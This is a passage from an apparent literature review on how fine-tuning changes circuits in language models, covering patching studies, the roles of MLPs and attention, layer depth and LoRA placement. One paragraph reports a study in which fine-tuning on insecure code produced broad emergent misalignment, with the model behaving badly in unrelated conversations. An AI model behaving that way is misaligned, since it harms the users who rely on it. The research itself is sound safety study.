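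These experiments also showed that two pathways can share most of their components yet behave very differently. For the same task, researchers had already worked out a pathway by hand. The smallest EAP pathway that contained 90% of its components had a faithfulness of zero. On subject-verb agreement, plain EAP failed largely because it missed one edge, from the embeddings to the first MLP.

### Evidence that fine-tuning strengthens an existing pathway

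Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a task in which the model must track which object is in which box. A typical prompt lists seven boxes and their contents ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, …") and ends with "Box F contains the". They compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it, none of them on this task. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations, Goat-7B on arithmetic using LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic data using full fine-tuning.

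They used path patching, which tests connections by replacing activations rather than estimating effects with gradients, and searched only for attention heads. Working backwards from the answer, they found 72 heads in four groups. Five heads gather information where the prompt first mentions the queried box. Another 20 identify the correct object's position in the list, and seven carry that position to the end of the prompt. The remaining 40, which the paper calls Value Fetchers, use the position to look up the object and copy it.

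They then ran those 72 heads, unchanged, in each fine-tuned model, setting all other heads to their average outputs:

| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same size scored about zero, below the 0.14 expected from guessing among the boxes. The old pathway therefore still works after fine-tuning, and in the two arithmetic models it works better than before. In Goat-7B, the pathway's accuracy rose by 7 points, compared with 16 for the whole model, so a little under half of the improvement shows up in the original heads. The experiment kept all the MLPs switched on, so it can't show whether their part in the task changed.

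When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat-7B and FLoat-7B from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, compared with 72 in Llama-7B. They take this to mean that fine-tuning adds components. But much of the difference comes from their starting sets, which had 200 candidate heads for each fine-tuned model and 90 for Llama-7B. Pruning removed only 25 heads from each set of 200 and 18 from the set of 90. Each larger set contains 54 of the 72 Llama-7B heads (75%), but its Jaccard similarity with the Llama-7B set is only 0.28 (54/193) because the sets differ so much in size.

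The reverse test suggests that many of the extra heads were already useful. When the researchers left only Goat-7B's 175 heads active in the untouched base model, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the whole base model. They suspect some of the disabled heads were pushing the model away from the right answer.

Patching the outputs of selected Goat-7B heads into Llama-7B tested which step had improved. Patching the Value Fetchers alone raised Llama-7B to Goat-7B's full accuracy, and the same worked with FLoat-7B. Patching the heads that carry the position also helped, but less. The base model can therefore use the fine-tuned heads' outputs. However, because the Value Fetchers come last, patching them also carries over any earlier improvement.

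The Value Fetchers aren't strictly necessary either. With all of them removed, Goat-7B still answered 41% of the questions correctly and FLoat-7B 51%, compared with 19% for Llama-7B without its own, smaller group. Other heads can evidently perform part of the same function. Removing the heads that detect positions lowered accuracy more, to 6% for Goat-7B and 19% for FLoat-7B.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, reached a similar conclusion with GPT-2 Small. They fine-tuned it directly on the task with two named people, in which "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" should continue with "Rebecca". After three passes through the training data, the right name led the wrong one by 11.5 points in the pathway they found. The original pathway's components, run in the fine-tuned model, came within 2.2 points of that.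 Existing heads, including those that push against the right name, acted more strongly, and some backup heads took on the main job of copying the name. The researchers concentrated on attention heads because they found no change in what the MLPs did.

Newer models show a similar continuity. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) studies prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, and ranks attention heads by how much they affect whether the model follows the prompt or its memory. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, the base and instruction-tuned versions shared eight or nine of their ten most important heads (a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 to 0.82). The paper concludes that tuning changes how strongly these heads act but otherwise leaves the circuit in place.

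### Evidence that the connections change

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies chose tasks the base model could already do. GPT-2 gets about 98% of the two-name prompts right, so Chhabra and colleagues' training had little left to teach it and may mostly have raised its confidence. Wang and colleagues therefore chose five kinds of arithmetic problem that their main base model, Pythia-1.4B, usually gets wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after LoRA training at rank 32, the largest plain LoRA they tried:

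| Task | What the corrupted prompt changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | the operation | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | the operation | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| Multiplication and division | the operation | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Number sequences | one term | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | the numbers or conditions | 18.8% | 92.8% |
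| Linear functions | the constant | 32.0% | 98.6% |

A pathway was extracted with EAP-IG before training and at each of ten checkpoints during it, using examples held out of the training data. Each pathway consisted of the top 5% of edges. Hanna and colleagues used only 1% to 2%, but on simpler tasks and a smaller model. Faithfulness stayed above 80% for most tasks. For addition and subtraction up to 100, it was 77.52% before training, and it stayed above 70% for the larger number ranges.

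To measure how much the pathways changed, they averaged the changes between neighbouring checkpoints and divided by the size of the first pathway:

change rate = (1/n) × sum over checkpoints of (nodes or edges that changed since the previous one) / (number in the first pathway)

If a pathway begins with 1,000 edges, and 300, 200 and 100 edges enter or leave it over three intervals, the average change is 200 edges per interval, a rate of 20%. Wang and colleagues report the ratio of edge to node change for three tasks, and in those tasks edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Changes became rarer as training went on and accuracy levelled off.

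In tests on addition and subtraction, edges also changed more than nodes in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and the largest model changed most. Full fine-tuning gave the same pattern as LoRA, as did AdaLoRA and IA3, which also train few weights. IA3 trains the fewest, and it changed the pathway less.

Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning added new nodes mostly in the middle and later layers, while the edges it added or removed were concentrated in the middle layers. Early layers hardly changed. For tasks other than addition and subtraction, the pathways relied more on later layers. Wang and colleagues later put larger LoRA matrices in the layers with the most edge changes.

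The evidence often cited for the claim about middle layers is a pattern described from drawings of the pathways, with no count to compare with chance. In a graph where every node connects to all later ones, over half of all possible edges have their midpoint in the middle third of the model, including those that run from an early layer to a late one. So some clustering there would appear even if edges changed at random. An edge into a middle layer also doesn't by itself show whether a head or an MLP is the important part.

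### What a faithful pathway means when the answers are wrong

A faithful pathway reproduces what the model does, including its mistakes. When Pythia-1.4B gets nine sums out of ten wrong, a faithful pathway mostly explains how it produces wrong answers. The corrupted prompts make this more likely, because replacing a plus with a minus can change the output of a model that can't add, as long as it has learned that plus tends to go with larger numbers. EAP-IG would then find the parts of the model that recognise the sign and guess a plausible size.

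Wang and colleagues calculate faithfulness as

1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)

where F(M) is the performance of the whole model and F(C) that of the pathway. If F were accuracy, a base model at 10% and a pathway at 8% would give a faithfulness of 80%, although both fail nearly every time. The formula also doesn't subtract what a fully corrupted model would score. Take a whole model that scores 1.0, a pathway that scores 0.8 and a fully corrupted model that scores 0.6. This formula gives 80%, whereas the one that Hanna and colleagues use gives 0.2/0.4, or 50%. The percentages in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

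The base model's pathway seems to reflect a consistent way of handling arithmetic prompts, even though the model rarely gets the right answer. When Wang and colleagues altered between 10% and 90% of the example problems and extracted the pathways again, those of the base and fine-tuned models kept a much larger share of their edges than those of a transformer with random weights. But if the model guesses before fine-tuning and calculates afterwards, we should expect some connections to change, because the two pathways support different behaviours.

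### Why edges change more than nodes

Pathways overlap more in their nodes than in their edges partly because a node stays in a pathway unless it loses every edge. Counted in the same way as GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B has about 230,000 edges among some 400 nodes. A pathway with 5% of those edges has more than 11,000, so the average node has over 50. Two random sets of 5% of the edges would share nearly all their nodes, but their edges would have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.026. Edges in real pathways are less evenly spread across nodes, which weakens this bias but doesn't remove it.

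High node overlap is also weak evidence of continuity because pathways for unrelated tasks have it too. In Gemma-2 models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a Jaccard similarity of 0.62 to 1.00 between the components of any two tasks' EAP-IG pathways when it selected the top 10%. Two of the tasks had identical sets. Hanna and colleagues studied much smaller pathways in GPT-2 Small and found similarities of at least 0.25 for nodes and often only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges. Node overlap before and after fine-tuning has to exceed the overlap between different tasks to show that fine-tuning preserved the nodes of one task in particular.

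Edge differences also need a baseline, since pathways can differ without any training. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted pathways for different versions of the same task in the same model, and their top 5% of edges had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.30 to 0.66. EAP-IG results can also vary between runs. A tiny change in score may move an edge near the cut-off into or out of the pathway, and each crossing adds to the change rate.

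*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) makes a direct comparison of this kind in studying how a number in the prompt shifts a model's later estimate towards that number. Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model shared 64% to 66% of their top edges. Within a single model, the pathways for low and high numbers shared 66% to 71%, so instruction tuning changed the edges only slightly more than switching from low to high numbers did. Wang and colleagues' models may have changed more, since they learned to do something new, but we can't tell from their ratio of edge changes to node changes.

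### Whether the choice of task explains the disagreement

The tasks differ less than it first appears, because both base models had some ability before fine-tuning. Llama-7B answered 66% of the box questions correctly, where guessing would give 14%, though it still had room to improve. Pythia-1.4B got nearly half of the easiest sums right, where random guessing would rarely succeed. If a base model's ability determines how much fine-tuning changes its pathway, then fine-tuning on addition and subtraction up to 100 should change the pathway less than fine-tuning on the same task up to 500, where the base model gets 9.9%. Comparing the change rates across the number ranges would test this within a single kind of problem.

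The training differed too. Prakash and colleagues tested models on a skill that had improved as a by-product of other training, while Wang and colleagues trained on the task itself. Direct training is more likely to create connections specific to the task. But Chhabra and colleagues also trained directly and found that the existing heads mostly grew stronger, so direct training alone doesn't explain the rewiring.

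The larger difference is in what the studies measured. Prakash and colleagues tested how well the base model's heads performed in the fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues instead counted changes among thousands of individual edges, and don't report how well the base model's pathway works in the fine-tuned model. Both findings can be right about the same model, because a pathway can lose many weak edges and still account for most of the model's performance on the task. Hanna and colleagues had already found that a moderate overlap predicts little about performance. Their pathways for two word-knowledge tasks had a node similarity of 0.58, yet one pathway reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the other's task, while the second reached only 0.2 on the first's.

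The missing experiment is to run the base pathway in Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models. If the base pathway recovered most of the new accuracy, "strengthening" would be the better description, even though many edges had changed. The case for a new circuit would be much stronger if the base pathway failed while the fine-tuned pathway succeeded. Across the studies so far, many of the important components remain the same after fine-tuning, and the evidence for a new circuit consists mainly of changed edges.

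### Medical questions and a shift towards earlier layers

*Unveiling Biomedical Question Answering Pathways in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025), a senior thesis at Brown University, compares pathways on a more realistic task. Wang used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 211,000 artificially generated examples from PubMedQA, a set of research questions to be answered from the abstracts of medical papers. Wang searched for pathways using plain EAP, without integrated gradients, on 100 yes-or-no questions. The corrupted prompts leave out the abstract in order to find the parts of the model that use it.

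Only 17 of the top 100 edges were the same before and after fine-tuning. The two pathways had 55 and 56 attention heads, with 28 in common. By contrast, 15 of the model's 16 MLPs appeared in both. MLPs 3, 4, 5 and 7 recurred even among the top ten edges. Wang suggests that MLPs form a stable core, perhaps holding medical knowledge, while heads adapt to the task.

The raw counts overstate the contrast between MLPs and heads. The model has 512 heads but only 16 MLPs, and one MLP handles as much of the residual stream as all the heads in its block together. With 100 edges, nearly every MLP can easily appear in both pathways. The overlap of 28 heads also shows substantial continuity, since chance would give only about six. Showing that MLPs matter more would require comparing each MLP with all the heads in its block and measuring the damage from removing each.

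The thesis also reports that the fine-tuned pathway shifts towards earlier layers. At 32 edges, few of its nodes come after layer 7, whereas Wang and colleagues found that new nodes appear in the middle and later layers. Differences in task and model complicate the comparison, as does the fine-tuned model's tendency to answer "yes" to almost every question, including 99% of those where yes was correct. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 63% to 67%. Without the abstract, the fine-tuned model still scored 64%, while the base model fell to 48%. A model that has learned to favour one answer needs less from the text, so it may settle on that answer in earlier layers.

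The thesis used plain EAP, which adds to the doubt. The abstract changed the fine-tuned model's preference for the right answer by 0.73 points on average, about three times as much as in the base model, yet the fine-tuned model's edge scores were much lower. Flat gradients, which EAP-IG corrects for, could cause this mismatch. The thesis reports no faithfulness score for either pathway, so the shift towards earlier layers could come from the scoring method rather than fine-tuning.

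## The evidence for and against middle-layer MLPs

The idea that middle-layer MLPs are critical to a fine-tuned task comes largely from research on how pre-trained models recall facts. Experiments on fine-tuned models partly support the idea, but their results often conflict on whether the important components are MLPs and whether they are in the middle layers.

### Tracing facts in pre-trained models

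In 2022 Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find where GPT models recall facts. The model completes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The researchers then add random noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer favors "Paris". With the noise still in place, they restore one part of the model to its value from the noise-free run and measure how much the probability of "Paris" recovers. They repeat this restoring form of activation patching across layers and token positions. The method traced facts to particular MLPs in the middle layers, as Keng and Sun (2026) recount in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*.

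This result doesn't establish which components fine-tuning changes. The models had not been fine-tuned, so the method located where they recall facts learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning could add a fact either by changing an MLP's weights or by changing what an earlier attention layer sends to an unchanged MLP. And many fine-tuned behaviours, such as refusing certain requests, involve little new factual knowledge.

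Keng and Sun's own experiment is more relevant to the question because it compares knowledge of medical terms in a general model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and a version fine-tuned on medical text. Both models answered 1,495 multiple-choice questions about what a term means. Because the residual stream is a sum, Keng and Sun could calculate what each head and each MLP adds directly to each answer's score, then check how often that contribution alone favours the right answer.

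The same four components ranked highest in both models: heads in layers 17, 26 and 31, and the MLP in layer 29. Only the head in layer 17 is in the middle third. However, the method is biased towards late layers because it ignores any effect a middle-layer MLP has through a later head. The fine-tuned model also scored slightly lower than the general one (74.1% against 76.1%), so the experiment shows where existing knowledge remained, not where fine-tuning added a new skill.

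### Passing on a change and storing it

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, the source of the 58.4% share for MLPs, studies fine-tuning itself. Its authors trained rank-8 LoRA adapters (the added low-rank matrices) on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 24 layers, using four datasets of Chinese instructions, English instructions, code and dialogue. They then disabled the attention output or the MLP output of one layer at a time and computed a contribution score:

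score = | p(t*) in the full LoRA model − p(t*) with the component disabled |

Here t* is the token with the highest probability under the full LoRA model. Suppose that probability is 0.80, and it falls to 0.50 without one layer's MLP and rises to 0.95 without that layer's attention. The scores are the sizes of these changes, 0.30 and 0.15, so the MLP's share in that layer is two thirds. The formula ignores the sign of each change, so attention gets the other third even though it lowered the probability of t*. The overall shares are calculated by averaging the scores over prompts and adding them up across layers. The MLP share was between 57.3% and 59.5% on all four datasets.

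The score combines what the model learned in fine-tuning with what the base model could already do. Given "Once upon a", the base model and the fine-tuned model will both predict "time", and every component that helps gets credit, even though the model didn't learn this from fine-tuning.

An appendix to the paper contains a better test. The researchers ran the model with the adapter switched off and recorded each block's outputs. They then put one recorded output at a time into the adapted model, which removes only the effect of the adapter on that output. They also report MLP shares for the model without LoRA, as a reference:

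| Dataset | MLP share, adapter's effect removed | MLP share, no LoRA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 62.4% | 58.1% | 4.3 points |
| Code | 63.8% | 60.0% | 3.8 points |
| Dialogue | 62.5% | 56.2% | 6.3 points |

The 58.4% figure is therefore close to what this model shows without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might explain four to six percentage points of it. That difference is probably real, since its 95% confidence interval stays above two points on every dataset and a rank-16 adapter gave similar results. But it supports a much weaker claim than "MLPs dominate".

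This study put adapters only in the attention layers, but a toy model shows how unchanged MLPs can still account for most of the effect of fine-tuning. Suppose a signal is 0 in the base model, and fine-tuning makes one attention layer add 1 to it. Three later, unchanged MLPs each add a copy of the signal they read, so it grows from 1 to 2, 4 and finally 8, with 7 of the 8 coming from the MLPs.

| Output returned to its base value | Final signal | Effect |
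|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | 0 | 8 |
| First MLP | 4 | 4 |
| Second MLP | 4 | 4 |
| Third MLP | 4 | 4 |

The MLPs' effects add up to 12 and the attention layer's effect is 8, so the MLPs' share of the total effect is 60%. But everything the model learned is in the attention layer, and the MLPs' weights are identical in the base and fine-tuned models. Grafting the attention layer's weights into the base model would therefore transfer the whole behaviour, while grafting the MLPs' weights would transfer none of it.

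In this example, the MLPs mediate the change and the attention layer stores it. Patching activations reveals mediation, and grafting weights tests for storage. A claim that middle-layer MLPs are "critical" could be about either. The difference matters in practice because intervening on an MLP that mediates a fine-tuned behaviour could block it while the model runs, but undoing the training requires finding the weights that changed.

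When training can change any weight, the MLPs change in a more complicated way than the attention matrices. Biderman and colleagues measured this in Llama-2-7B, fully fine-tuned on a large body of code (reprinted on HackerNoon as *How Module Type and Rank Impact LoRA's Effectiveness in Model Training*). For each matrix, they counted how many independent directions were needed to account for 90% of the variance in the weight change. The count was higher in MLPs than in attention, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last.

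This fits the claim on both points, but a change that spreads over many directions is not necessarily important. The shape of the matrices may also explain part of the difference between MLPs and attention. Llama-2-7B's attention matrices are square, while its MLP matrices are almost three times as long as they are wide, and even random changes would spread over more directions in the longer matrices.

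### Early layers in the LoRA study

The depth results in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* are evidence against a special role for the middle layers. For each of four datasets, *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* ranked the model's 24 layers and kept the top seven. Only layers 0, 1 and 2 were in the top seven for every dataset. The list for dialogue data (0, 1, 2, 7, 10, 12 and 21) includes two layers from the middle third, and the list for code includes three (10, 12 and 14). Seven layers picked at random would include 2.3 on average.

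MLPs also have their smallest lead over attention in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the split between MLPs and attention was about 65 to 35 in the first 20% of the layers, 55 to 45 between 20% and 60% of the depth, and 60 to 40 after that. If middle-layer MLPs had a special role in fine-tuning, one would expect their lead to be largest there.

Early layers have an advantage in this kind of test because their output feeds into every later layer, where any disturbance can grow. The ranking also partly reflects the base model. When the researchers zero-ablated layers of the untouched model, the order of importance had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the order in the trained model, and of up to 0.89 with other adapter settings. So this study doesn't show that fine-tuning acts mainly on early layers, but it does remove one of the more direct pieces of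 evidence that people might cite for the middle layers.

### How the counting changes the answer

A study of tool calling shows that the same set of measurements can support either MLPs or attention. A language model often has a list of tools, such as a weather service or a calendar, and has to name the right one for a request. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of requests that need different tools. They copied the output of one attention head or one MLP from the second request's run into the first request's run, and measured how much the score of the first request's tool changed. They repeated this for every head and every MLP in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, averaging over ten pairs of tools.

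| Effect on the tool's score | Gemma 3 4B: attention | Gemma 3 4B: MLP | Qwen 3 4B: attention | Qwen 3 4B: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all components | 73.3 | 17.8 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| Average component | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.022 | 0.094 |
| Strongest component | 6.48 | 2.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Five strongest, summed | 16.1 | 6.8 | 1.45 | 1.49 |

Attention heads account for 80% of the total effect in Gemma and 88% in Qwen, but they outnumber MLPs by 272 to 34 in Gemma and 1,152 to 36 in Qwen. The average MLP has 1.94 times the effect of the average head in Gemma and 4.19 times in Qwen. Among the strongest components, attention is well ahead of the MLPs in Gemma and about level with them in Qwen.

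Wu and colleagues prefer to compare the strongest components, since a model with more heads will tend to have a larger sum. That is sensible for someone who is looking for a few important parts. For the question of whether MLPs or attention do more of the work, the sum is fairer than it looks. Each block has one MLP and one attention layer, so comparing the sums amounts to comparing whole layers of each kind. On that basis attention is ahead by a factor of about four in Gemma and seven to eight in Qwen. (The heads' separate effects need not add up to the effect of replacing the whole attention layer, so these factors are rough.)

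Even when both studies compare whole layers, attention leads in the tool-calling study and MLPs lead in the LoRA study. The kind of swap may explain much of this. In the tool-calling study, the two prompts differ in the request, but the model names the tool only at the end of the prompt, and only attention can carry the difference from the request to that point. Disabling an output, or resetting it to its value without the adapter, also affects all the processing within a single position, where MLPs do much of the computation.

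The middle third of the layers accounted for 33% to 37% of the summed effects, barely more than an even spread would give, and the final third accounted for more. Gemma's two strongest heads are in layer 17 of 34, in the middle of the network, but its clearest MLP effect came from the first layer. Replacing that MLP's output at the tokens where the requests differ closed about a third of the gap between the two tools' scores, although the result varied widely between pairs. For this task in Gemma, the middle of the network mattered mainly because of its attention heads.

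These models were instruction-tuned on many tasks at once, and the patching ran between two prompts in the same model. The results therefore describe how a fine-tuned model chooses a tool, but they don't separate what it learned in fine-tuning from what it could already do.

### Training only the MLPs or only the attention matrices

Another approach is to train only one kind of layer and see how well the model learns. This shows where a change could be stored, but ordinary fine-tuning may store it elsewhere, as the BitFit example showed. If training only the MLPs works much better than training only the attention, that is still evidence that MLPs are a good place for the task.

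He, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Matrix in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, found that attention was the better place. Their method, Sparse Matrix Tuning, divides the weight matrices into blocks of 256 by 256 entries. It measures the gradients during a short warm-up of 100 steps, and from then on trains only the blocks with the largest average gradients. They used it to train about 0.84% of the weights of LLaMA-7B on commonsense questions, and varied how they divided this budget:

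| Share of trained weights in MLPs | Share in attention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 76.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 77.3% |
| 25% | 75% | 77.8% |
| 0% | 100% | 78.7% |

The method put 95% of the trained attention weights in the value matrices. Training only the value matrices scored 78.5%, nearly matching the best result, compared with 75.3% for the query matrices and 73.9% for the key matrices. Grafts in RoBERTa were also skewed towards value matrices, and the LoRA study found a similar pattern, with value matrices accounting for 46% of the attention adapters' effect.

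*LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, reached the opposite conclusion. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying LoRA only to the attention matrices worked clearly worse than applying it only to the MLPs, and applying it to both worked no better than MLPs alone. The number of trained weights doesn't explain the difference, because attention-only LoRA at rank 256 (about 250 million weights) did worse than MLP-only LoRA at rank 128 (about 240 million). MLP-only LoRA also outperformed attention-only LoRA in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in training on a small set of reasoning examples, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

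The two experiments set the learning rate differently and used different models, and both differences could matter. Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate separately in each condition. He, Jiang and colleagues kept all the other settings the same when they moved weights between MLPs and attention, so the learning rate may have suited attention better than the MLPs. The gap was only two points, so that might be enough to reverse the order. In Llama-3.1-8B, several heads share one set of keys and values, which makes its value matrices a quarter of the size of those in LLaMA-7B. If attention learns a new task best through its value matrices, attention-only training has less capacity in the newer model. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

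Thinking Machines provides the stronger evidence of the two on whether LoRA works better on MLPs, because it tested more models and kinds of training and tuned each condition. Attention-only training can still be useful, and smaller experiments suggest the difference is often modest. *D2-LoRA* (2026) reports that its LoRA variant averaged 76.4% accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when it adapted only attention. Adding the MLPs raised this to 77.2% and tripled the number of trained weights. With another variant, *ChainDoRA* (2026) reports 70.9% for MLPs alone and 72.3% for MLPs together with the query, key and value matrices, so attention contributed something there that the MLPs could not fully replace.

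In one reinforcement learning case, MLP changes were hardly needed. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained small adapters on the base Qwen2.5-1.5B model to imitate the output probabilities of a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. The base model solved 23.3% of a set of mathematics problems. A rank-32 adapter on all four kinds of attention matrix raised this to 49.5%, and a rank-8 adapter on the attention output matrices alone, with only 688,000 weights, reached 48.2%.

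The paper's conclusion that the effect of reinforcement learning is concentrated in the output matrices goes further than the evidence. The adapter shows that changing these matrices is enough to imitate the trained model, but an adapter of the same size in the MLPs might do just as well. The paper's adapter also learned from a model that had already found the solution, and the paper cautions that learning the same thing from scratch in so small an adapter may be harder.

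### Rank-one adapters

A rank-1 adapter is the smallest possible LoRA. It reads a single direction in a matrix's input and writes a single direction to its output, so it is comparatively easy to study. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) uses these adapters in both the attention and MLP matrices to teach a model to reason, then removes them in groups.

Removing all the attention adapters reduced performance, but it stayed above the base model's. Removing the MLP adapters reduced performance severely, to below the base model's on one of the three tests. The MLP adapters were therefore necessary in this trained model, and the attention adapters couldn't replace them. When the researchers removed adapters one at a time, those on the MLPs' gate matrices had the strongest average effect.

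The attention and MLP adapters were trained together, so each group could have come to rely on the other. The drop below the base model suggests that the attention adapters hurt performance without the MLP adapters. It does not show that attention adapters trained alone could not have learned the task. The layers with the largest effects were 44, 45, 46 and 62, which the paper describes as mid-to-late. The result is therefore good evidence for the role of MLPs but only partly supports the claim about middle layers.

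Results from small adapters may not carry over to full fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Training Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws produced this broad misbehaviour with LoRA at low ranks but not with full fine-tuning.

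They also compared the overall shift in each model's activations with a direction that represents a misaligned persona. They used cosine similarity, which is positive when two directions agree and negative when they oppose each other. The similarity was +0.17 for a rank-one adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, and no LoRA rank they tried gave a negative value. Full fine-tuning thus differed from a very large LoRA. If the fine-tuning method can change whether the behaviour appears, it can presumably also change which layers the behaviour depends on.

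### Safety training in the middle layers

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives the best support for the middle layers, though not for MLPs over attention. Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at reasoning, so the researchers looked for the LoRA placement that best balanced safety and reasoning. Each MLP in their Qwen models has a gate matrix and an up-projection, which both map the input to a larger vector, and a down-projection, which reduces the vector's size again. Adapting only the up-projection was often as good as adapting the whole MLP, and better on two coding tests. Adapting only the down-projection was noticeably worse.

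In a separate comparison of depth, adapting the middle layers (17 to 32) gave a better balance than adapting early or late layers, and came close to the results of adapting all layers. The grafting results in RoBERTa lacked this kind of control.

However, the measure reflects the balance between refusal and reasoning, so a placement can score highest without being the best place to learn refusal. Middle layers might score highest because changes there damage reasoning less. The up-projection result compares parts of the MLP with one another, so it doesn't show that MLPs work better than attention for this task.

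### How often "MLP" and "middle" hold together

| Source | Do MLPs come out ahead of attention? | Do middle layers come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* | Yes, but by little more than without LoRA | No, early layers do |
| Wu and colleagues | Only per component | No, the final third does |
| Keng and Sun | No, three of the top four are heads | No, mostly later layers |
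| HackerNoon (number of directions in the change) | Yes | Yes |
| He, Jiang and colleagues | No | Not compared |
| Thinking Machines | Yes | Not compared |
| *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* | Yes | Partly, mid-to-late layers |
| *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* | Compares only parts of the MLP | Yes |

There is reasonably good evidence for putting LoRA adapters in MLPs, but weaker evidence that MLPs are generally the parts that produce a behaviour. The evidence for the middle layers is weaker still. The layers that matter can be early, middle or late, depending on the task and the measurement, and the report that edge changes in arithmetic models cluster in the middle layers included no count to compare with chance. Only the study of full fine-tuning on code supports the role of both MLPs and the middle layers, and it measures the complexity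 of the weight changes rather than their effect on behaviour.

Even if MLPs do better than attention on average, and the middle layers do better than the others, it doesn't follow that middle-layer MLPs do best. The early MLPs could account for the first advantage and the middle-layer attention heads for the second. In Gemma, for example, the strongest effects on tool choice came from heads in the middle of the network. A direct test would train the same number of weights in each of six places, the MLPs and the attention matrices of the early, middle and late thirds, with a separately tuned learning rate for each. If the claim is right, the middle-layer MLPs should perform best on most tasks.

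## Which attention heads matter, and how they are found

A researcher can test all of a model's MLPs in a few dozen runs, but Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and any subset of them might produce a fine-tuned behaviour. Which heads look important depends a good deal on whether researchers test them one at a time or in groups.

### One head compared across two models

One researcher's exploratory study, posted on an online forum, gives a simple example of ranking heads by patching from another model. It compares Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version on a small rephrasing task. The prompt asks for new adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog" and starts the answer with "The". A model that rephrases should continue with "swift", while one that only copies will continue with "quick". The score of "swift" minus the score of "quick" averaged 7.37 in the instruction-tuned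 model and −1.02 in the base model.

Like Keng and Sun, the researcher calculated how much each head adds directly to this difference. Head 31 in layer 30 added 5.7 in the instruction-tuned model and 2.13 in the base model. Its attention to "quick" also rose after tuning, from 0.37 to 0.85. This head seems to lower the score of whatever word it attends to, a role known as copy suppression. Fine-tuning apparently strengthened a role the head already had, much as Prakash and colleagues found for tracking objects in boxes.

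Besides measuring the head's direct contribution, the researcher tested its effect by copying its output from the instruction-tuned model into the base model. This closed 20% of the gap between the two models (about 1.7 of 8.4 points), just enough to make the average favour "swift". No other head closed more than 6%. The gain was less than half of the 3.57-point difference in direct contributions, possibly because later parts of the base model partly cancel the stronger signal or because normalisation shrinks it.

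Head 31 therefore contributes to the new behaviour but isn't sufficient for it. The study didn't remove the head from the instruction-tuned model, so we don't know whether it is necessary. The study also covers only one type of sentence and leaves out the chat format that the instruction-tuned model normally receives.

### Why single heads can look unimportant

The obvious test of necessity is to ablate each head in turn and rank the heads by how much performance falls. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows what this can miss. The experiment zeroed the outputs of heads in the first layer of a transformer, alone and together, and measured accuracy on a test task:

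| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Head 3 | 83.1% |
| Head 6 | 80.7% |
| Head 14 | 77.2% |
| Head 15 | 59.6% |
| All four of these | 15.1% |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 84.7% |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 12.9% |

The four separate losses add up to 36.6 points, but removing the four heads together costs 69.2. The control set shows that a model can lose four heads from this layer without any harm to the task. Predictions of ordinary text got worse by about the same amount in both cases, so the damage was fairly specific. (The table doesn't prove that head 3 contributes anything, since the other three might produce the whole loss. To find out, one would have to remove those three with and without head 3.)

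Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it as the gap between a head's direct effect and the damage done by removing the head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also found that after a whole attention layer was knocked out, another had a larger effect.

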